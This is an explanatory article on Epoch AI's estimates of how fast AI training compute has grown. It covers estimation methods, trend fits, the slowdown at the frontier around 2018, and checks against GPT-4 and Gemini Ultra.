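# Epoch AI's later estimates of training compute growth, including the 4-5x per year figure

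## What is training compute growth, and what had the 2022 study found?

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a neural network. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output falls from the target, adjusts every parameter slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in that process. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which means a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that researchers write them in powers of ten: 1e25 FLOP is 10 to the power 25 operations. (FLOP/s, with the slash, is a chip's speed.)

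Researchers follow training compute because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because it is easier to measure than the quality of data or ideas. It has grown by a roughly steady multiple each year for more than a decade. In 2022, a group that went on to form Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured that multiple. In May 2024, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI repeated the measurement with about three times as many models and recommended a single summary figure of 4-5x per year.

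The count covers the final training run, including any fine-tuning at the end. It leaves out earlier trial runs and the compute used to run the model for users afterwards. Trial runs are left out partly because developers seldom report them, according to Epoch AI's 2022 methods guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) also leaves out failed experiments, but it counts the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards.

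### Two ways to estimate it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) points out that few developers publish their training compute. Outsiders usually have to work it out from whatever else the developer disclosed, and they have two methods for doing so.

One is to count operations. For a dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the rule of thumb is:

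training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. The forward pass takes about 2, because each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about 4, because it needs two calculations per layer, each about as large as the layer's forward pass. One computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other computes how it depends on the layer's inputs.

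The rule ignores some operations, such as the extra computation needed for long texts, but the error is small in practice. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8e25 FLOP from the rule and 4.06e25 from a detailed calculation. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule should count only those active parameters.

The other method starts from the hardware:

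training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the manufacturer's peak speed that the chips reach. It always falls well short of 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives a typical range of 30-50% for large training runs.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023, to estimate its training compute by both methods, and Epoch AI's *Records* gives the calculations. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives 6 × 7e10 × 2e12 = 8.4e23 FLOP. Meta also reported using 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak of about 312 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the hardware method gives 7.7e23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 9%.

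The two methods do not always agree that closely. When Epoch's researchers ran both on a handful of models for the 2022 guide, the results differed by up to a factor of 1.7. They prefer counting operations when they have the details, because the other method usually requires guessing how fully the hardware was used. Comparing the methods also makes the estimates look somewhat more reliable than they are, because only well-documented models allow both calculations.

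For models whose makers disclose little, the errors can be far larger. Epoch AI gives each record a grade, which stands for a 90% interval:

| Grade | True value probably lies within |
|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3, up or down |
| Likely | a factor of 10 |
| Speculative | a factor of about 31 |

OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the bottom grade, Speculative, because Epoch had to infer its hardware and training time from secondhand reports. The high end of a Speculative estimate is nearly a thousand times the low end. When even secondhand reports are missing, Epoch sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute such scores usually take.

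### From scattered models to a growth rate

On an ordinary chart of compute against release date, the latest models would flatten everything earlier against the axis. Taking the logarithm of compute turns steady exponential growth into a straight line, which an analyst can fit by standard regression:

log10(compute) = a + b × year

This is a log-linear fit. The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) by which compute grows each year. The yearly growth rate N is 10 to the power b, and the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln N.

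| Growth per year | Doubling time | OOMs per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | 10.0 months | 0.36 | 64x |
| 4x | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 1,024x |
| 4.4x | 5.6 months | 0.64 | about 1,650x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125x |

Training compute doubles about every six months if it grows 4x per year, and about every five months if it grows 5x per year. That small difference compounds: over ten years, 4x annual growth multiplies compute by about a million, and 5x by nearly ten million.

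Doubling times are safer than slopes for comparing the 2022 results with later ones, because rounding distorts the slopes. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives the slope for 2010 to 2022 as "0.7 OOMs/year". Ten to the power 0.7 is 5.0, which would mean growth of 5x per year. But the same row of the table gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, which is 4.4x per year, so the slope must have been close to 0.65 and rounded up. When the fit starts in 2012 instead, the doubling time is 5.7 months and the slope is rounded down to 0.6, which converts to 4.0x. The doubling times differ by only a tenth of a month, but the rounded slopes convert to 5x and 4x. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, also gives 0.7 OOMs per year for frontier language models, but with a doubling time of 5.2 months, which does correspond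 to 5x.

Sevilla and colleagues used the bootstrap to put a range around the slope. They drew a random sample from their models, with repeats allowed, and refitted the line. They did this 1,000 times and reported the interval that held the middle 95% of the results. In each round they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two to simulate estimation error. That allowance is reasonable for well-documented models but much too small for one that Epoch would now grade Speculative.

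Errors in individual compute estimates have little effect on a trend fitted over many years. Between 2010 and 2022 the fitted line rises from about 1e15 to 6e22 FLOP, a factor of 60 million, so a threefold error for one model barely changes the slope. Random errors also tend to cancel. Errors matter more over two years, when 4x annual growth gives a 16-fold increase and 5x gives 25-fold, a gap smaller than the error on a single Confident record. Errors in the same direction don't cancel. If outsiders consistently guessed too low for recent models whose developers disclose less, the fitted trend would be too shallow, and resampling the same data would not reveal it.

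The interval also describes only the line. Individual models lie far above and below it, often by a factor of ten or more.

### What the database contains

The dataset behind these estimates began as the 123 systems that Sevilla and colleagues gathered for the 2022 paper. Epoch AI now lists 3,731 models in it and gives a training compute figure for 1,429 of them. It marks 1,128 models as notable, and the trend analyses draw on the notable ones.

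In 2022, a model counted as notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important state-of-the-art result or deployment in a notable setting. For models from 2020 onwards, which were too new to have gathered citations, the researchers used their own judgement. The 2024 update kept essentially the same criteria, but Epoch has since tightened them. In Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the citation threshold is 5,000, and wide use means more than a million monthly users. A new criterion admits models that cost over $1 million to train, or over 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is higher. State-of-the-art results and historical significance still count, and staff can add a model at their discretion.

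The sample is therefore a list of conspicuous models, and the growth rate across all trained models might be quite different. The direction of the bias is also unclear. Including models because they were expensive adds large recent ones, which should raise the estimated growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues expected their own preference for notable models to lower it, because the very largest models in their data were growing more slowly than the rest. They also warned that the data overrepresented academic publications and underrepresented closed commercial systems.

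### The 2022 results

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute began growing much faster around 2010. Across 19 models from 1952 to 2010, it doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. It then doubled every 5.6 months across 98 models from 2010 to 2022, as deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) became the main approach in the field. Epoch AI restated this faster rate in its 2024 update as 4.4x per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.8x to 5.3x.

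Growth rates were similar across most of the field. Training compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision models and every 4.8 months for language models, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. Game-playing systems showed no consistent trend.

Before the 2022 study, the best-known figure came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than tenfold a year. Sevilla and colleagues found a similar rate when they limited their data to roughly the years OpenAI had covered. Across 31 models from September 2012 to December 2017, compute doubled every 3.7 months. They saw two possible explanations for the slower growth over the full period. Growth might have slowed after 2017, or, in the explanation they favoured, a group of exceptionally large models had split off from the rest in late 2015, and a single trend line fitted to both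 groups was too steep.

The breakaway group started with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and its members used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the earlier trend suggested. Sevilla and colleagues attributed this to large companies with large budgets. Compute grew more slowly within the group, doubling every 9.9 months across its 16 models, or about 2.3x per year (95% interval 1.6x to 3.0x). They suggested several possible causes for the slowdown, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of making huge clusters work together, budget limits, and large models that companies never disclosed. They also wrote that it "might be the result of noise".

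That caution was reasonable, because the group had only sixteen models and the researchers had picked them out by eye before choosing a statistical cut-off to match, 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of the time. Moving the cut-off changed the result little (the doubling time stayed between about 10 and 12 months), but including or excluding individual models could change it a great deal. Among only the models that set a new record for compute, the doubling time after 2015 was about a year if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two later versions of the Go program AlphaGo, were included. Without those two, it was much the same as before 2015.

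The two trends could not both have continued for long. The paper's fits put the training compute of the large models more than a thousand times above that of the ordinary ones in 2016, but only about 30 times above it by early 2022. At those rates, the ordinary models would have caught up in about another five years. Unless the largest models started growing faster again, the distinction between the two groups would become meaningless. The authors said they were not confident in that distinction, and the 2024 update replaced the large-model category with a simpler one, the ten largest models at any given time.

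## How did the 2024 update arrive at 4-5x per year?

For its 2024 update, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to several groups of models and picked one range to summarise the results. The two broadest groups were the full set of notable models and the frontier models, which used the most training compute of their time.

### All notable models

For notable models, Epoch AI again used a log-linear fit with bootstrapped intervals, this time with 333 compute estimates, up from 98. Training compute grew 4.1x per year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% CI 3.7x to 4.6x). The 2022 figure was 4.4x, and each estimate lies inside the other's interval.

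This agreement is weaker evidence for an unbroken trend than it looks, because the two studies share about twelve of the fourteen years. Their results would probably have been close even if growth had changed in 2022. Sevilla and Roldán also fitted a line to only the models released after February 2022 and got 4.4x per year, with a 90% CI of 1.5x to 11.8x.

Epoch noted how wide the interval was, but still took the result as a sign that the trend had held. The result is too uncertain to show that. The low end of the interval, 1.5x per year, means a doubling about every 20 months, roughly the pace of the decades before 2010. The high end, 11.8x, means a doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI reported in 2018 for the fastest years of the deep learning boom. Growth could have halved or doubled after February 2022 and still fallen inside the interval.

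The interval is wide because the window is short and the models differ greatly in compute. At 4.4x per year, compute rises about 28-fold in 27 months, but a typical notable model lies a factor of about 60 above or below the long-run trend line, judging by the fit's mean squared error. A few unusually large or small models near either end of the window can therefore change the estimated slope a lot. Over the full fourteen years, the trend line rises by a factor of several hundred million, so the same scatter matters much less.

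### A new definition of the frontier

Sevilla and colleagues had set their cut-off for large-scale models at 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models published within two years of the one being classified. The 2024 update replaced this with a running top ten, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

Under the new rule, the training compute of frontier models grew 5.3x per year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% CI 4.9x to 5.7x). The 2022 figure for large-scale models was 2.3x, so growth at the top might seem to have more than doubled. But the two figures differ in rule, data and period. Sevilla and Roldán also applied the old rule to the 2024 data, which helps to separate the causes:

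| Rule | Data | Years covered | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 standard deviations | 2022 | late 2015 to early 2022 | 2.3x (95% CI 1.6x to 3.0x) |
| 0.76 standard deviations | 2024 | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x (90% CI 3.4x to 4.0x) |
| Running top ten | 2024 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (90% CI 4.9x to 5.7x) |

The change of rule alone accounts for the step from 3.7x to 5.3x, because the data and the years are the same. The step from 2.3x to 3.7x reflects both new data and a longer period, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. The 2022 study's search for large-scale models began in late 2015, so its 2.3x leaves out the rapid growth of the early 2010s, which the 3.7x includes. Notable models give a clearer view of the effect of new data, because their definition hardly changed. Their growth rate moved only from 4.4x to 4.1x.

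The choice of rule matters so much because the old rule compared each model with the average. Its cut-off rises roughly as fast as the average, and 3.7x is close to the 4.1x for notable models in general. A fairly constant share of models also qualifies under the old rule, however many there are. In one of the 2022 study's checks, 20 of 83 models from 2016 to 2022 qualified. So as the database grows, more models count as large-scale, including some well short of the largest. Adding fifty small models would lower the old cut-off but would not change the top ten. Sevilla and Roldán preferred the new rule partly for this reason, and partly because it came closer to what they would intuitively call the frontier.

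The top-ten cutoff is arbitrary, so Epoch AI repeated the fit with other cutoffs. From the top five to the top twenty, the growth rate stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x per year. The choice of cutoff therefore makes little difference, but this check rules out few other problems. The groups overlap heavily (every top-five model is also a top-twenty model), so any fault in the underlying data would affect them all.

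Training compute also grew faster for frontier models than for notable models as a whole, and the intervals for the two growth rates don't overlap. If both trend lines are right, the gap between a typical frontier model and a typical notable one widened about 30-fold between 2010 and May 2024. The 2022 study had found that compute grew more slowly for the largest models than for the rest. Timing partly explains the difference, because most of the widening happened before about 2018.

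### The slowdown around 2018

A single straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that the growth rate never changed. To test this, Epoch AI compared four shapes:

- a simple exponential, which is one straight line
- a kinked exponential, which is two lines with different slopes that meet at a break date
- a discontinuous exponential, which is two lines that need not meet, so compute can jump at the break
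- a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

(The update's tables call the kinked shape a "discrete acceleration", even where growth slows down.)

Two lines can always follow the data at least as closely as one, so a better fit alone proves little. The Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC, corrects for this:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of models, and L is the likelihood, which is higher when the shape fits better. Lower scores are better. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds 5.8 points, so it lowers the score only if the improvement in fit subtracts more than that. A kink needs two extra parameters, a second slope and a break date. A discontinuity also needs a third, the size of the jump.

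As a second check, Sevilla and Roldán used cross-validation. They split the models into ten parts, fitted each shape to nine, measured its error on the tenth, and rotated through all ten. A shape that follows noise should do badly on models it was not fitted to. They also repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

For notable models, no shape clearly beat the simple exponential. The exponential had the lowest BIC, at 1,351.9, followed by the hyperbolic curve at 1,354.5. The hyperbolic curve did slightly better in cross-validation, with an error of 3.24 against 3.27. The kinked fit suggested that growth sped up to about 5.6x a year after December 2018, but the 90% interval for that slope ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x. In some resamples, the break fell so late that only a handful of models determined the slope after it. Sevilla and Roldán concluded that they could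 not rule out an acceleration.

The result was much clearer at the frontier, where growth had slowed. Both curves with a break outperformed the simple exponential in every resample.

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already found a slowdown in the same database. Lohn looked at models with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A kinked line with a slowdown fit the data better than a straight one by 32 BIC points. On the scale Lohn gives, a difference of 5 to 10 is already strong evidence. Epoch AI places the slowdown Lohn found at around 2017.

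Lohn's result shows that the slowdown also appears under a different definition of the frontier, but it is not independent confirmation because it uses Epoch's own data. A weakness of Lohn's rule is that one extreme record raises the bar for every later model. Epoch makes the same criticism in its update, but loosely describes the rule as selecting models "within a 10%" of the record, which would be far stricter than the rule Lohn used.

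### The two AlphaGo models

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, were the first models to exceed 1e23 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that they used more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. The next model of similar scale was Google's chatbot Meena, in 2020.

Leaving them out hardly changes the growth rate over the whole period, but it changes the recent rate a good deal. These are the results for the frontier in Epoch AI's update:

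| Shape | BIC with AlphaGo models | Recent growth | BIC without them | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 239.3 | 5.3x | 222.4 | 5.3x |
| Kinked | 201.4 | 3.3x | 201.5 | 4.2x |
| Discontinuous | 195.1 | 4.4x | 203.2 | 4.8x |
| Hyperbolic | 276.1 | not given | 261.6 | not given |

(BIC scores are comparable only within a column, because the two columns use different sets of models.)

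The kinked fit is the most sensitive because its two lines have to meet. The AlphaGo models sit very high on the chart just before the break in January 2018. They raise the meeting point, which makes the line before it steeper and the line after it shallower. In the discontinuous fit, the later line can start lower, so leaving out the AlphaGo models raises its slope by less, from 4.4x to 4.8x.

Sevilla and Roldán left the two models out of their preferred estimate because they considered them atypical of modern machine learning. Both were game-playing systems, which spent most of their compute simulating games to generate training data. Excluding them is reasonable, but it is a judgement about relevance. Nobody had found an error in the compute estimates, and DeepMind did train models of that size in 2017.

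Epoch AI therefore prefers to describe the frontier with the kinked fit that excludes the AlphaGo models, in which growth slows to 4.2x per year (90% CI 3.6x to 4.9x) after a break in the trend. For growth to average 5.3x per year over the whole period, it must have been roughly 6.5x per year before the break. The break could have come at any time between October 2016 and August 2019.

The evidence that growth slowed is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate afterwards. Without the AlphaGo models, the kinked fit beats the discontinuous one by only 1.7 BIC points, which is insignificant on Lohn's scale. Cross-validation hardly separates the shapes, with errors of 0.51 for the kinked fit, 0.53 for the simple one and 0.54 for the discontinuous one. With the AlphaGo models included, the update is inconsistent about which fit is best. Its main text calls the kinked fit, at 3.3x, the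 best one, but its table and a footnote show the discontinuous fit, at 4.4x, ahead by 6 points. The 3.3x figure fairly illustrates how much two models can move the kinked fit, but it is not the best estimate with those models included.

These choices greatly affect forecasts. Over five years, growth of 3.3x per year multiplies compute by about 400. The multiple is roughly 1,260 under the preferred kinked fit, 2,600 under the discontinuous fit without the AlphaGo models, and 4,200 under the simple exponential.

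A smaller ambiguity is whether the intervals are 80% or 90% intervals. Epoch AI labels the range for the break date as 80% in the main text but 90% in the appendix table. Within the appendix, it describes the intervals as 80% in the text but 90% in the column headings. If the interval around 4.2x is an 80% interval, the 90% interval would run from about 3.4x to 5.1x.

### Why growth slowed, and whether it is still slowing

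Sevilla and Roldán offered a tentative explanation, which they called a "compute overhang". In the early 2010s, researchers ran experiments that were small relative to the available hardware. Once they saw that larger neural networks gave better results, they could scale up quickly by using more existing chips. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed to the pace at which companies could build or buy them.

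The history in OpenAI's 2018 analysis fits this account. Most of the results it covered from 2012 to 2014 used 1 to 8 graphics processors (GPUs), and the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. A hundred of the faster chips from the second period, each running at a third of its 10 trillion FLOP/s peak, would need nearly a year to reach 1e22 FLOP. So the threshold is about the most compute one would expect a training run on a cluster of that size to use. This makes the account plausible but doesn't test it, and Sevilla and Roldán said they were not confident in it.

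Lohn blamed diminishing returns instead. In Lohn's estimates, raising a model's training budget from $10 million to $100 million increases its success rate on a set of programming problems only from about 65% to 75%. Diminishing returns at that scale might well make a company hesitate in 2023, but they poorly explain a break around 2018, when OpenAI believed the largest training runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars. The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, which Sevilla and colleagues had suggested as one cause of slow growth among large models, came too late to explain the break.

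Part of the slowdown could also come from gaps in the database. Epoch AI says its coverage of language and vision models is most thorough from 2018 onwards and less so for 2010 to 2018. If coverage improved gradually over those years, the earliest top-ten lists would be missing some large models, and the early trend would look steeper than it was. The effect is probably small, since the largest models are the hardest to overlook, but the change in coverage falls close to the start of the slowdown.

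The update reports strong evidence of a slowdown at the frontier and also argues for a trend that "has not slowed down in recent years", but the two statements are about different periods. Frontier growth fell once, around 2018, from well above the rate for notable models to about the same rate, and Sevilla and Roldán saw no sign of a further fall by May 2024. However, the trend shapes they tested allow only one change in growth rate, so a second, more recent slowdown would have been hard to find, particularly with so few frontier models each year.

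A later analysis by Epoch AI supports the post-2018 figure. It estimated that frontier training compute had grown 4.17x per year since 2018, with an 80% interval of 3.74x to 4.62x. The estimate was stable for the top five, ten and fifteen models, and changed little when the fit started in 2017 or 2019.

### From several fits to one range

Epoch AI based the 4-5x figure on several estimates rather than a single fit. It found growth of 4.1x per year for notable models, 5.3x for the frontier over the whole period and 4.2x for the frontier since 2018. Rates were near 5x for the largest language models and for two of the three leading companies it examined. Sevilla and Roldán judged 4-5x a fair summary of these results and called the conclusion tentative.

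The 4-5x range is therefore not a confidence interval, and Sevilla and Roldán gave no probability that the true rate lies inside it. The frontier's long-run rate of 5.3x is above the range, and the interval around the post-2018 rate extends below it, to 3.6x. Sevilla and Roldán described the frontier's growth since 2018 more narrowly, as 4x per year, but said they were not confident in that interpretation.

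## Did language models, leading companies and GPT-4 fit the same rate?

The trends for notable and frontier models include all kinds of AI systems. Epoch AI also fitted separate trends to language models and to three leading companies. It also checked whether training compute growing 4-5x per year from the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have reached that of the largest models of 2023.

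### Language models

Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x per year between June 2017 and May 2024 (90% CI 7.4x to 12.2x), which at first seems not to fit the overall rate of 4-5x per year. The doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues reported in 2022 is equivalent to only 5.7x per year, but their fit began in 2009. The newer fit begins with the Transformer, the network design that came to dominate language modelling, because the database held only 21 compute estimates for earlier language models.

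Growth was much less steady among the ten largest language models of the time. Epoch AI compared the same trend shapes as for the frontier:

| Shape | BIC | Cross-validation error | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 151.2 | 0.51 | 10.0x (8.3x to 12.0x) |
| Kinked in June 2020 | 136.3 | 0.42 | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) |
| Discontinuous in June 2020 | 135.7 | 0.44 | 6.7x (3.5x to 9.3x) |

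Both shapes with a break scored about 15 BIC points better than the simple exponential, and they scored better in 98% of resamples. The date of the kink is uncertain, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021.

Epoch's tentative explanation is that language models were catching up with the rest of AI. The original Transformer took 7.4e18 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's later table of notable models. Google's BERT-Large took 2.8e20 in October 2018, OpenAI's GPT-2 took 1.9e21 in February 2019, and GPT-3 took 3.1e23 in May 2020. That is a 42,000-fold rise in three years, or about 36x per year. Developers could presumably move so fast because other areas of AI already had the chips and budgets for much larger runs. Once language models were the largest AI systems, further growth required clusters that nobody had built before. Language models have stayed at the top since. Of the 81 models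 known in April 2024 to exceed 1e23 FLOP, Rahman and colleagues counted 69 language models.

The starting date affects how far behind language models began. The later table lists Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, at 6.6e21 FLOP, about 900 times as much as the Transformer and more than GPT-2. From GNMT to GPT-3, training compute grew only 2.9x per year.

The size of the gap also depends on the version of the database. Epoch's later table puts AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero at 3.4e20 and 6.5e20 FLOP, more than a hundred times below its 2024 estimates. On those figures, GNMT was the largest model of any kind until May 2018. So the catch-up account describes Transformer-based models well but not language models in general. The measured slowdown doesn't depend on the AlphaGo estimates, because the fit contains only language models. (The lower estimates also strengthen the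 case for leaving the AlphaGo models out of the frontier trend, which Epoch did for a different reason.)

The growth rate after 2020 is less certain than the slowdown. The kinked fit gives 5.0x per year and the discontinuous fit gives 6.7x, but they differ by only 0.6 BIC points, which is negligible. GPT-3 came out just before the break, and in the later table no language model used more compute until August 2021. The largest language models released in between used about a quarter as much. GPT-3 therefore flattens the kinked fit's second line, much as the AlphaGo models did at the frontier. Epoch preferred 5x but accepted that the evidence was consistent with growth of up to 7x.

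Epoch found no such slowdown in the full set of notable language models, where the simple exponential fit better than every alternative by at least 10 BIC points. The catch-up account can explain this too, because smaller models still had room to grow after the largest ones had reached the frontier.

The 5.0x figure adds less support to the 4-5x range than an independent estimate would. After 2020, the largest language models were mostly also the largest models of any kind, so the figure relies on much of the same data as the 4.2x estimate for the frontier since 2018. Epoch AI's dashboard still uses the figure, now for the five largest language models.

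### Leading companies

Epoch AI next looked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI, which together had made two of the three largest models known in May 2024. For each company, it kept the models that had at some point ranked among that company's ten largest.

| Company | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x (2.5x to 10.2x) |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x (3.8x to 6.1x) |
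| Meta AI | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x (4.8x to 10.1x) |

These are 90% intervals according to the main text, but Meta's is an 80% interval according to the appendix. All three include 5x, but OpenAI's also includes half and double that rate. Only Google DeepMind's interval is narrow enough to give much support to the 5x figure.

Assigning models to companies took some judgement. Google DeepMind formed in April 2023 from the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain, so Epoch pooled the earlier models of both with those credited to Google or Google Research. For Meta, it included everything credited to Facebook. For OpenAI, it dropped a small image model from the December 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method. The paper predates OpenAI's official start and was meant to demonstrate the method. The model used 6.2e14 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute of OpenAI's August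 2017 system for the video game Dota, so including it would have made OpenAI's growth look far steeper.

Epoch left out Anthropic because it was newer and had released fewer models, although it was near the top of the field in training compute. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, estimated that Anthropic used 4e24 FLOP to train Claude 2, the third-largest training run known at the time.

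Cottier and colleagues also compared companies, tracking only each company's largest run so far. Google's record, excluding DeepMind, grew about 10 million-fold in 11 years, or 4.3x per year. The records of OpenAI and Meta grew about a million-fold in six years, or 10x per year. Young companies show the same catch-up effect as language models, because their first projects are small and can grow quickly until they reach the leaders' scale. Meta's 7.1x may partly reflect this, since its largest models had always been at least a factor of six behind the frontier.

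Epoch's selection rule probably adds to the effect. A company's first ten models all enter its top ten, however small they are, while later models have to be large to qualify.

OpenAI's five flagship GPT models are too few to give a reliable growth rate. A line fitted to them gives 10.9x per year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. On the later table's figures, compute rose about 100-fold in the eight months from GPT-1 to GPT-2, about 160-fold in the next 15 months to GPT-3, and about 70-fold in the 34 months after that to GPT-4, which is only 4.5x per year. The 10.9x average is therefore below the early growth rate and above the recent one, and Epoch preferred the estimate from OpenAI's wider set of models.

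Growth in Google DeepMind's training compute, by contrast, may have accelerated recently. Its Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, used an estimated 5e25 FLOP, about seven times as much as Google's PaLM 2 had used seven months earlier. Growth was less unusual over a longer period. Google's PaLM used 2.5e24 FLOP in April 2022, and growth from there to Gemini Ultra was about 6x per year.

Epoch AI's statistical test for a break in Google's growth was inconclusive. The discontinuous fit beat the simple exponential by 34 BIC points but did worse in cross-validation, with an error of 1.50 against 1.37. The two fits with a break also gave different rates of recent growth, 3.5x per year for the kinked fit and 5.2x for the discontinuous one. Both put the break in January 2018, almost six years before Gemini Ultra. The test could hardly have detected an acceleration that began with Gemini Ultra, because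 Epoch allowed a break only where at least ten models remained on each side. The result is therefore not evidence that Google's growth was steady.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Epoch's last check was a retrodiction, which means using a trend to "predict" values that are already known. It started from GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the decade, with 3e23 FLOP on 28 May 2020. OpenAI released GPT-4 2.80 years later, and Google announced Gemini Ultra 3.52 years later. For a growth rate of N, the predicted compute after t years is:

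compute = 3e23 × N^t

| | 4x per year | 5x per year | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.4e25 | 2.7e25 | 2e25 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4.0e25 | 8.7e25 | 5e25 |

Epoch rounds the four predictions to 1e25, 3e25, 4e25 and 8e25. Both estimates fall between the predictions for 4x and 5x. Solving for N gives the growth rate that each model implies:

- GPT-4: (2e25 / 3e23)^(1/2.80) ≈ 4.5x per year
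- Gemini Ultra: (5e25 / 3e23)^(1/3.52) ≈ 4.3x per year

The predictions match the compute estimates for Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 well, but those estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP marks both as low-precision. The Gemini Ultra estimate rests partly on benchmark scores, and estimates from benchmark scores alone are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put the implied growth rate anywhere from 3.4x to 5.3x per year. For GPT-4, Epoch AI's documentation allows an error of a factor of about 31 either way, so the implied rate could be anywhere from 1.3x to 15x per year. The 4x and 5x predictions for GPT-4 differ by less than a factor of two, so the comparison is too imprecise to show which rate fits better.

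The growth rate also depends on which models are compared. Epoch notes that earlier record-breaking systems, including PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG (from Microsoft and Nvidia), also lie close to the extrapolated line. But the chart spans many orders of magnitude, so a model can look close to the line and still be off by a factor of two. By the later table's estimates, compute grew only 2.2x per year from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021, and 3.1x per year from GPT-3 to PaLM in April 2022. The same check, run just before GPT-4 came out, would have given a growth rate below 4x per year.

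A more basic problem is that Epoch fitted its rates to data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the trend should come close to both. They are only a small part of the data, so the check isn't completely circular, but it tests consistency more than prediction.

Sevilla and Roldán recognised this and refitted the trends using only models released by June 2020. They found growth of 3.2x per year for notable models (90% CI 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x). Starting from GPT-3, these rates predict 7.7e24 to 6.6e25 FLOP for GPT-4, a nearly ninefold range. Using the lower bound for notable models and the upper bound for frontier models widens the range to between 4.8e24 and 1e26 FLOP. For Gemini Ultra, the central rates predict 1.8e25 to 2.7e26 FLOP.

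Epoch called these projections "significantly more uncertain" but still reasonably consistent with the two models. Both estimates fall inside the ranges. However, a forecaster in 2020 predicting the largest future model would most naturally have used the frontier rate, and would have overestimated GPT-4's compute by a factor of three and Gemini Ultra's by a factor of five. The update also describes its 5x prediction as similar to the frontier trend before 2020, but its own figure for that trend is 6.9x.

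Even so, Epoch's method would have predicted GPT-4's compute better than the published alternatives. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, extended from GPT-3, predicts 2.8e26 FLOP for GPT-4, which is too high by a factor of about 14. In a 2021 analysis described by Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled and that compute had taken more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020. That pace predicts less than 8e23 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of about 25. Lyzhov's main evidence was that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch's revised estimate for AlphaGo Zero puts the ratio at nearly 500.

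The later models drew the two growth rates together:

| | Growth, data to June 2020 | GPT-4 prediction | Growth, data to May 2024 | GPT-4 prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 3.2x | 7.7e24 | 4.1x | 1.5e25 |
| Frontier models | 6.9x | 6.6e25 | 5.3x | 3.2e25 |

In June 2020, therefore, neither trend showed growth of 4-5x per year. That range emerged as four more years of data raised the lower rate and reduced the higher one. The earlier and later intervals do not overlap for the frontier and barely overlap for notable models, even though the later fits also cover the earlier years. Growth at the frontier had slowed, while compute for notable models as a whole grew faster after 2020 than before. Language models probably account for much of that acceleration, since their compute was rising 9.5x per year as they became a larger part of the field.

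## Has the 4-5x rate held since May 2024?

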